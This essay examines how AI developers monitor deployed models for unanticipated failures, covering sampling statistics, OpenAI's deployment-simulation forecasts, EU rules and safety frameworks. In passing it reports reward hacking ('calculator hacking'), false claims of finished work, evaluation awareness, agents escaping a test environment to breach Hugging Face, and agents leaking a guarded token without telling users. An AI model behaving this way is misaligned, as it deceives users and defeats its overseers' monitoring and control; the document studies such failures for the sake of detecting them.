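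This limit is much lower than 2.86 because the rule assumes that reviewers would have recognised even one case. That assumption can be reasonable for a known failure with an accurate grader. If the grader catches only half of all cases, the limit doubles to 6/N. Nobody was looking for unlisted failures, so an empty record means only that no one noticed one. If someone thinks of a failure type later, a developer should apply the rule to it only after a grader has rechecked the sample with the new instructions.

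The rule is also useful for testing an auditor. A developer could invent 20 failure types, hide ten examples of each among the sampled conversations and see how many types the auditor reports. An auditor that found all 20 could still be missing up to about 14% of similar types (the rule gives 15%, which is slightly too high for a sample this small). This would be a better test than one success in hindsight, although real failures may be harder to spot than invented ones, since whoever writes the examples knows what is wrong with them.

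#### The Good–Turing estimate

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next incident will belong to a type that nobody has seen yet. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The formula is

chance of a new type = number of types seen exactly once / number of incidents

If reviewers have sorted 200 incidents into types, and six of those types have occurred only once, the estimate is 6/200, or 3%.

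To see why this works, suppose the 200 incidents arrived in random order. The last one was of a new type only if none of the other 199 shared its type, which is true of six incidents. The last incident therefore had a 6 in 200 chance of being of a new type, and the next one should have about the same chance.

The estimate is rough because it rests on a count of six, which would be consistent with anything from about 1% to 5%. It is also an estimate of how often new types will occur, not how many exist. The 3% could come from six unseen types that each account for 0.5% of incidents, or from 300 that each account for 0.01%.

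Multiplying the estimated share of failures that belong to unseen types, 3%, by the overall failure rate shows how often those types occur. If failures of all kinds occur in 1,000 of every 100,000 turns, and the 200 incidents are a random sample of them, unseen types account for about 30 failures per 100,000 turns, or about 300,000 over a billion turns.

Random sampling is the hardest condition to meet. If the 200 incidents come from a public database, the estimate applies only to the next incident that reaches the database, and failures that attract little notice may never reach it. The estimate also assumes that the mix of failures stays the same, so a developer has to start again after a major new release.

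The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers divide incidents into types. Splitting a single type of ten incidents into ten types raises the number of types seen once from six to 16, and the estimate from 3% to 8%. Reviewers should therefore agree on a rule for separating types before they begin.

#### Why these figures do not measure severity

All three calculations depend on how often a failure type appears, regardless of how much harm it does. A stray goblin and working instructions for a nerve agent have the same detection threshold, although 28,600 goblins would do almost no harm and one set of instructions might be a disaster. The Good–Turing estimate also doesn't indicate how harmful the next new type will be. Reviewers can't safely assume that unseen types resemble the ones they have found, because the same cause may make a failure both rare and severe. For example, a failure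 may occur only in response to an unusual request that a few dangerous people make.

A developer can partly allow for severity by having people read every conversation that looks severe, even if it is the only one of its kind. This lowers m to 1 for such failures, but rare ones still require very large samples. With the same 0.5% limit, a developer would have to review about 530 million turns to be almost certain of seeing a type that occurs once in 100 million turns.

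Reliability may be a bigger obstacle than cost. At Clio's 2024 price, summarising 530 million conversations would cost about $260,000, which a large developer could afford. It is harder to make an inexpensive model reliable enough to recognise a single case of a failure that nobody has described. Even if the model raised a false alarm in only one conversation in 10,000, people would have to read 53,000 flagged conversations to find the few that mattered.

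## Forecasting a new model's failures from past conversations and checking the forecast

A search of the logs can find a new failure only after users have encountered it. OpenAI tries to do much of this searching before release with Deployment Simulation, the method behind the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which replays past conversations. Researchers look for new failures in the replies and also forecast every known failure type, so they can later compare the forecasts with what happened. Williams and colleagues tested the method on models in the GPT-5 series.

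### The five steps

1. Sample past conversations. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Generate the next reply with the new model, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Audit the replies for new failure types.
4. Freeze the graders and forecast the rates. The researchers write grader instructions for any new type, then stop changing all the instructions. The rate of each failure in the simulated replies is the forecast for real use.
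5. Repeat the measurement after release. The same graders label real replies from the new model. The researchers check whether they missed a failure type, whether each rate moved in the expected direction, and how close each forecast was.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. But the graders label only the final reply, so they would probably miss harms that build up gradually.

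Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison a fair test of the simulation, but it doesn't test the graders. If a grader wrongly flags 50 harmless replies per 100,000 both times, the forecast can look accurate even though both rates are too high by 50 per 100,000.

### What the study covered

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Of the 20 failure types, 11 concerned unsafe content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

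The researchers left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees' conversations, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The main results therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT conversations and provide little evidence about agents or companies' own tools.

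Only the GPT-5.4 forecast was blind, meaning the researchers made it before seeing the real rates. It used conversations with GPT-5.2 to predict failures between 7 and 21 days after GPT-5.4's release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Predicting rises and falls

The simplest use of the simulation is to predict whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the Challenging Prompts tests, which cover nine types of unsafe content. Nine types across three changes of model give 27 comparisons.

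| Change in the real rate | Correct direction, simulation | Correct direction, Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The simulation did much better on large changes but no better on small ones. This is reasonable for a useful but noisy method, since large changes matter more. However, a developer can't know before release which changes will be large.

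The evidence for a gap on large changes is also weaker than it looks. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecast, although a forum post by Williams and colleagues attributes the simulation's 92% success rate (12 of 13) to the GPT-5.4 study alone. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties. No model failed its extremism test, so it could not predict a direction, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and Challenging Prompts got 7.

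### Predicting the rates themselves

OpenAI reports that the median error across all 20 failure types and three forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That high correlation mostly reflects that some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

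The formal test also compared the simulation with this no-change forecast. It scored each forecast rate p against the number of failures K in N real replies:

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the observed count was less surprising under the forecast. The simulation scored lower than the no-change forecast for 11 of 20 types, but its average score was slightly worse.

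A few common failures largely determined this average. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts roughly cancelled its gain from anticipating the rise in lying about tools, and its poor forecast for calculator hacking then turned the average against it. The 20 types are therefore weaker evidence for or against the simulation than one might expect from their number.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the no-change forecast. The simulation was closer than that forecast for 8 of the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Splitting the types this way favours the simulation, because the types that changed most are those where the no-change forecast was most wrong. Still, a developer who always expects no change will never get a warning, so the simulation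 can be useful even if its average score is no better.

The simulation also has consistent biases, so it can predict directions well and levels poorly. For harassment, it gave 37.6 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2, when the real rate was 56.0, and forecast 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rate was 63.4. Both simulated figures were far too low, but they correctly implied that little would change.

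A developer could therefore use the simulation only to estimate the relative change, then apply that change to the last real rate. For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to 63.4. Across the nine content types with published figures, this would have reduced the typical error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4. The typical error of the no-change forecast was a factor of 1.6. The gain is small and was calculated after the results were known, but the idea seems worth testing on the next model.

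### What the preregistration does and does not protect

Preregistration means publishing predictions and the planned analysis in advance, so that researchers can't adjust them to fit the results. Williams and colleagues filed theirs on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. They first looked at the real rates the next day. They therefore made all the reported forecasts without seeing the results, but made some of them after the release.

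After seeing the results, they found and corrected two mistakes, although each correction made their own method look less good. A programming error had affected the rates they estimated from Challenging Prompts, and correcting it improved those estimates. A copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

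The table shows the p-values at each stage. A lower value means stronger evidence that the simulation was better.

| Version | Against the no-change forecast | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20, still blind | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final version, corrected after seeing results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, each difference between their scores is equally likely to be positive or negative. With nine content types, there are 512 ways to assign the signs, and 24 of them give the simulation an advantage at least as large as the one in the final data, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

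The p-value of 0.047 is below the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory, because the final analysis differed from the one they had registered and they had already seen the outcomes. The correction seems honest, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the same p-value came from an analysis that had followed the registered plan.

The Challenging Prompts estimates were also a fairly weak baseline. The researchers converted test scores into expected rates by fitting a separate line for each failure type, using only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. The simulation's advantage came almost entirely from non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism. The difficult prompts may still contain useful information that a line fitted to three points cannot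 extract.

### Imperfect simulation or changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The replay had the same model and conversations as real use, so any systematic gap between the two had to come from the simulation. The difference between the replay and the original forecast showed the effect of people using the new model differently.

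The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, the replay of the model's own conversations gives 20, and the forecast from older conversations gives 30. The simulation halves the rate and the older traffic raises it by half, so the final forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

Faults in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, but with a perfect simulation it would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's own, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can repair its software but can't control how people use a new model. However, none of these releases drastically changed what the models could do, and a major new feature could alter the traffic much more.

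The real rates also varied while the same model was in use. For the typical failure type, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Changes between models were larger than those within a deployment only for the types with the largest variation. Some of the weekly variation may come from edits to the system prompt, whose effect the researchers could not isolate. A model therefore has no fixed failure rate for a forecast to match, and the no-change forecast is hard to beat partly because most changes between models are small compared with the variation within a deployment. Williams and colleagues had sampled traffic from a long period, and they suggest using the most recent traffic instead.

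### Can models tell that it is a simulation?

A simulated deployment is still a test, so evaluation awareness could distort it. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways, using replies from GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector judges the transcript to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
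| The model's reasoning discusses how people might grade or monitor it | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2, which read the whole transcript and had to label it as real use or a test. The results measure how well a model can tell the difference when asked, not how often it notices unprompted. Many of the detector's mistakes on real traffic involved homework or people casually testing the chatbot.

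These results strongly favour real conversations over invented ones, at least for GPT-5.2. But an average may not represent the conversations that matter most. A commenter on the team's forum post asked whether models become suspicious mainly in safety-relevant situations. The reply mentioned tool errors and files that had changed unexpectedly. Williams and colleagues note elsewhere that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so models may be most suspicious in the situations where failures are most likely.

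Newer models also seem more likely to suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because the original traffic came from several models, GPT-6 Astra's higher rate could mean that it recognised the simulation or that it is more suspicious everywhere. Measuring its evaluation awareness in real traffic would help to show which. OpenAI also found that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally common in real and simulated traffic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI has since reported even more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. The 2026 result for GPT-5.2 may therefore not hold for later models.

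### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result can depend on files or network services that have since changed. If given access to the live systems, an unreleased model could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator four aids:

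- the original conversation, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of the same final turn. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

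This measure depends on how good the judge is. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge later simulations, it chose the simulated version only about 42% of the time. The simulations are still fairly realistic by this measure, but a model under test may also become better at telling them apart from real conversations.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI has kept using the method with growing confidence. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the forecasts experimental and warned that they were sometimes significantly biased. By July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used them to report expected changes, such as about 30% fewer false claims to have completed work. It compared simulations of the new and old models, which removes any bias that affects both equally.

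Checking the forecast has proved harder to keep up. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation so much since making them. It promised to make such checks a priority. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a frozen copy of the old graders and running them again on the new model's real traffic.

Coding agents provide a partial check. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions at severity level 3, which a reasonable user would strongly object to, than GPT-5.5. When staff began using the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. The simulation predicted an improvement for GPT-6 Astra, with 34 tasks flagged at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but flags for searching for credentials became more common. The drop in flagged tasks is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

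### Testing with public conversations

Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

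Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the graders worked without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar failures rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance.

An outside auditor could use such results to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to verify a developer's claim that a rate has fallen by 30%. The figures may also be better than they would be for another company's models, because the WildChat conversations came from ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to run the same comparison on their own traffic.

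### Evidence on failures nobody listed

The main evidence for using the method on unanticipated risks is that the audit detected calculator hacking, in hindsight, in a simulated release of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied.

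Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was relatively easy to find because it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so the simulation contained many examples. The audit would probably have missed the same behaviour if it had first appeared in GPT-5.4. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 simulated replies, and the researchers assume only that their audit finds types of misbehaviour with at least ten cases. Real users would have encountered it about 35 times per 100,000 turns. A fault in the simulation can therefore hide a new failure as well as distort the rate of a known one.

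Neither the audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic nor the audit of the simulated GPT-5.6 Sol found a new type of failure. The simulation also contained no calculator hacking. These are good signs, but they can't show how sensitive the audits are, because nobody knows whether there was anything to find.

OpenAI ran a more informative test on the monitor for its coding agents. The monitor's instructions describe the known categories of misbehaviour, plus a catch-all category for anything else. The researchers removed a known category from the instructions, or nearly all the detail about it, and checked whether the monitor still flagged cases of that kind. This simulates an unlisted failure and measures how often the monitor detects it, which a single success in hindsight can't show.

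The monitor still gave 95% of the level 3 cases a severity of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so more than half of such failures would have received a rating that reviewers were unlikely to look at. Without a description of a failure, the monitor seems quite good at detecting that something is wrong but much worse at rating how serious it is. OpenAI was developing extra stages to send unusual cases at levels 1 and 2 to reviewers.

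## What rules ask for and what developers do

OpenAI voluntarily tests its monitors and publishes its forecasting errors. The European Union's AI Act requires some monitoring after release, but companies still decide nearly everything about how they do it.

### The EU duty for high-risk systems

Article 72 of the Act sets out the duty, and the European Commission's *Article 72* page gives the wording as of July 2026. The duty applies to providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chatbot would usually be in neither group.

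Providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. This monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which is one source of emergent risk. They describe this work in a monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation.

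Article 72's requirement of active collection is more demanding than NIST's voluntary MEASURE 3.1, since a complaints inbox would hardly satisfy it. But Article 72 does not mention distributional summaries, detection thresholds or a search for risks that nobody listed, so a provider that tracked only average accuracy might well comply. Article 9, on risk management, comes a little closer by requiring providers to evaluate other risks that may emerge from the monitoring data, but they don't have to search for them in any particular way.

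The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements begin for high-risk systems in the listed uses, 16 months later than planned |
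| August 2, 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay covers the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements, while the monitoring duty in Article 72 is in a different part. But a provider can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply yet, so in practice the monitoring duty will probably begin when those requirements do.

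The 2026 regulation also removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission will publish a voluntary template three months before the first requirements begin. The stated advantage is that providers can design monitoring to suit their own organisation, but different providers' results may be impossible to compare.

According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market when the requirements begin is subject to them only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. This exemption makes more sense for a machine that works the same way every year than for AI, where risk can grow because the users change. An old system with the same design and a million new users would apparently remain exempt, unless it was intended for public authorities.

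### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Separate rules cover the models behind chatbots. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later. The 2026 regulation did not postpone them. Developers can show that they comply by following the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means. The code's safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models.

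Under the code, companies analyse risks through model evaluations, risk modelling and monitoring after release. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes companies applying these methods to each risk they have already identified. Monitoring of this kind would help with a known risk that turns out to be more common than expected, but less with a risk that nobody has identified.

The commitments on serious incidents are more specific. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises them as follows:

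- Companies look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users, downstream developers and others a clear way to report them.
- They report a serious incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity.
- They send updates every four weeks until they have resolved it, and a final report within 60 days after that.
- Each report covers the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the root cause and any corrective action.

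These reports could well reveal a new type of failure, but only if it was serious, and calculator hacking would probably never have qualified. They would also have the same denominator problem as the public databases.

The 2026 regulation's more important effect may be to give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The office can order such a company to keep data, explain its system and allow inspections. In principle, investigators could search stored logs for a failure that the company had never counted, as long as the search concerned compliance with the Act.

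### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's 2026 review of monitoring helps explain why regulators don't specify a method. Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and common terms are still at an early stage. They drew on about 200 outside experts, staff from more than ten federal agencies and 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories.

| Category | Question | One reported problem |
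|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Unclear baselines |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little research on feedback loops between people and AI |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
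| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and policies? | Few checks for breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Incident logs that miss harms spread over thousands of people |

None of the categories is specifically for unanticipated risks. Calculator hacking would probably belong under functionality, and emotional dependence under human factors. The omission is reasonable, because an unlisted failure can appear in any category. But a company that divided its monitoring staff along these lines might assign nobody to look for unlisted failures.

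Several of the reported gaps directly affect the search for unanticipated risks. Participants asked whether anyone had set performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Without a baseline, a developer can't identify deviations to rank. Developers also often lack ground truth, a trusted set of correct answers to compare with real outputs, and they can't prepare one for a failure that nobody has listed yet.

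One participant asked how measurements of drift change when developers act quickly on what monitoring shows. If a developer fixes each problem as soon as it appears, a flat failure rate could mean either that nothing is drifting or that the fixes are keeping up with the drift. A dated log of every fix would help to tell these apart.

Information sharing is also poor. Each public incident database has its own criteria, and some participants did not know where to report strange model behaviour that was not a security flaw. Others did not know what anyone was supposed to do about an anomaly. As a result, a company can fail to anticipate a risk that another company already knows about.

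The review catalogues what experts said and wrote, so it can't show how many companies have each problem. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before OpenAI's simulation study. Although the work is described as "early stage", sequential tests and disproportionality analysis are decades old, and according to one paper in the review, other relevant methods may already exist under different names. The bigger gap is evidence that these methods work on deployed language models.

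### What developers promise

Twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have published safety frameworks, or policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

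Each framework received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on most criteria. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The overall scores, which are weighted averages, ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

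The criteria on new risks produced some of the lowest scores.

| Criterion | Best score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended search for new kinds of risk before release | 10% | 12 of 12 |
| Process for identifying new risk domains after release | 50% (Meta and Cohere) | 9 of 12 |
| Way of adding new risks to the company's risk models | 75% (Meta) | 10 of 12 |

Even the best of these processes are fairly modest. Meta describes regular workshops and exercises to identify new threats, but doesn't say how often they take place. It considers adding a new risk only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so it may miss abilities that cover only part of a scenario. Cohere's process mostly deals with security flaws.

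Some commitments have weakened. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated team effort to find and add new categories of risk. The version that Stelling and colleagues assessed no longer did. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework listed the evidence that monitoring should use, including misuse incidents and results from continued testing. The third version replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring".

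These low scores are good evidence of what companies have promised but much weaker evidence of what they do, because Stelling and colleagues left out system cards, research papers and unpublished practice. Anthropic, for example, could earn points for the practice described in its Clio paper only if its framework described it too. The rates from real use that OpenAI published for GPT-5.4 and that Sharma and colleagues published for Claude would not have counted either, because they appeared as research.

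A framework's score can also overstate what a company does, because the company may break its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. A framework can also get a high score for a process that works badly, because the criteria cover only whether the company describes a process.

The assessors were not entirely independent, because they work or worked at SaferAI, which helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. G42 came third. They disclose this link and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. The scores are also going out of date. Anthropic, for instance, released a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment ended.

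Companies wrote these frameworks for catastrophic risks, so it would be unfair to expect them to include a plan for catching calculator hacking. The frameworks should still cover unlisted risks that turn out to be catastrophic, but most barely mention how the company would find one.

### Medical AI

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-release surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Medical AI should be an easier case to monitor, because a tool that reads scans has one defined task, a regulator, and patients whose diagnoses doctors can often confirm later.

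A missing plan doesn't prove that nobody monitors the tool, since some hospitals may monitor it themselves. But 9% is very low for products that can injure patients. Most of these tools have a known failure to track, such as a missed tumour. If companies seldom plan to track even known failures, they are unlikely to look for unlisted ones in open-ended products without outside pressure.

The EU sensibly limits the extra work. If a company already runs a monitoring system under the rules for a product such as a medical device, it can add the AI monitoring to that system, provided that this gives equivalent protection.

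### Why developers do not do more

Cost is one of the reasons participants gave NIST, especially for long tasks by AI agents. Companies also struggle to hire people who know what to monitor. These are real obstacles for small companies and for any method that needs people to label thousands of conversations. They are less convincing as reasons for a large developer not to use automated reading, given how little Clio cost to run.

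Privacy is a better reason, because protections like Clio's can hide rare failures too, and contracts can keep business customers' logs out of reach.

Competition discourages both monitoring and disclosure. A company that delays a release to investigate an odd result may lose users to a rival that did not investigate. Participants also said that customers would not pay for monitoring unless they saw a need for it, and that companies had little incentive to report incidents.

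Legal exposure makes this worse, because a record of a failure may later become evidence against the company that found it. Published promises also create legal risk. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. What counts as a violation is still unclear. The law should encourage companies to keep their promises, but since a commitment to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate, it may also encourage them to promise less.

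### The case against heavier duties

The best argument against stricter rules is that nobody yet knows which methods work. If regulators prescribe one now, companies may have to keep using it after better ones appear. A paper in NIST's review warns that standards written today will probably be inadequate within a year. The EU's experience gives this some support, because the EU set dates for its high-risk requirements before the standards were ready and then had to move the dates.

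A single rule would also suit some products badly, and paperwork can displace the work itself. One participant told NIST that researchers sometimes wait months for approval of studies that are exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. A stricter duty to monitor would probably lead companies to read more private conversations.

These arguments are strong against prescribing a method but weaker against requiring disclosure. A regulator could let each company search as it liked, then require it to disclose its sampling rules, its graders' error rates and its detection threshold, or to state that it had done no search. Williams and colleagues published their sampling rules and detection threshold for GPT-5.4, so at least part of this disclosure is feasible for a large developer.

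The Commission could include these items in its template for monitoring plans, although the template will be voluntary and cover only high-risk systems. Voluntary disclosure may remain uncommon, because a company that admits it could miss a failure affecting 3 in every 100,000 turns may look worse than a competitor that publishes no figure.

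## What monitoring after release cannot do

Better disclosure would show how good a company's monitoring is, but even very good monitoring has limits. One is that it cannot prevent the harm that occurs before anyone notices a failure.

### Harm before the alarm

The number of cases that occur before a developer stops a failure is roughly

cases = failure rate × turns per day × days of delay

The delay lasts from the start of the failure until the fix reaches users. Suppose a failure occurs in 3 of every 100,000 turns of a chatbot that handles 100 million turns a day, or 3,000 times a day. If the delay is five days, about as long as OpenAI took with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, there will be 15,000 cases. If each wastes a minute of someone's time, the total loss is 250 hours. If each costs a user $50, the total is $750,000, which a large developer could repay. Most people would tolerate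 such losses in a useful product.

Sampling can cause much of the delay in detecting a problem. If the failure rate doubles from 3 to 6 per 100,000 turns, a betting test needs 260,000 graded turns to detect the increase. A developer that grades 20,000 turns a day would take 13 days to reach that number, and users would experience about 78,000 failures in that time, half of them due to the increase. Grading ten times as many turns a day would cut both the wait and the number of failures before detection by a factor of ten.

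Grading more turns cannot prevent a catastrophe caused by a single failure if only the failure itself can set off the alarm. The developer has to wait for the first case, which takes 1 / (failure rate × turns per day) days on average. With that delay, the formula always gives one case, however rare the failure is. A failure that occurs once in 10 billion turns would take about 100 days to appear in this chatbot. Faster monitoring could prevent a second case but not the first, which is too late if the first starts an epidemic.

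The developer can do better if a harmful act takes several steps and the early ones leave a record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but that monitoring was not running at the time. The estimate is OpenAI's own and concerns an incident it had already studied, but a day's warning could be enough to stop an attack. Monitoring that began at release would have missed the whole episode, because the agents were in a test rather than a released product.

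Monitoring that checks every conversation doesn't have to wait for a sample. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for misuse immediately after it replies. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Since June 2026, this method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. But a 1% false alarm rate still produces too many flagged conversations for people to read them all, so they can read only those with the highest priority scores.

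Asking a model what it did can also work surprisingly well. In an experiment by the company AE Studio, coding agents had to guard a secret token while other agents offered help in exchange for it. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the token told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Developers can't count on future models to be as candid.

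### Staged release and incident response

A developer can also limit early harm by releasing a system to a few users first. The next table compares a full release of the same chatbot with a release to 1% of its traffic. It assumes that reviewers notice a failure after ten cases and then need two days to withdraw the model.

| | Full release | 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Time until ten cases, at 3 per 100,000 turns | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
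| Further cases during the two days | 6,000 | 60 |
| Chance that a one-in-a-billion failure appears within two weeks | 75% | 1.4% |

The smaller release prevents about 99% of the harm from the common failure, but the rare failure will probably not appear until the developer has moved on to a full release.

The choice of first users matters as well as their number. In 2026, Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, only to cybersecurity firms so that they could repair important software. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, wider access was to depend on how this limited release went. This was a sensible way to reduce misuse, but records of how these firms used the model reveal little about what criminals would do with it.

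Once a developer finds a failure, it needs a plan for responding. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted one from cybersecurity before most developers had published anything similar. It has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. In the third stage, the developer can choose among five kinds of correction:

- blocking particular users
- limiting how often people can use the model
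- removing or filtering some of its abilities
- prohibiting some uses
- shutting it down

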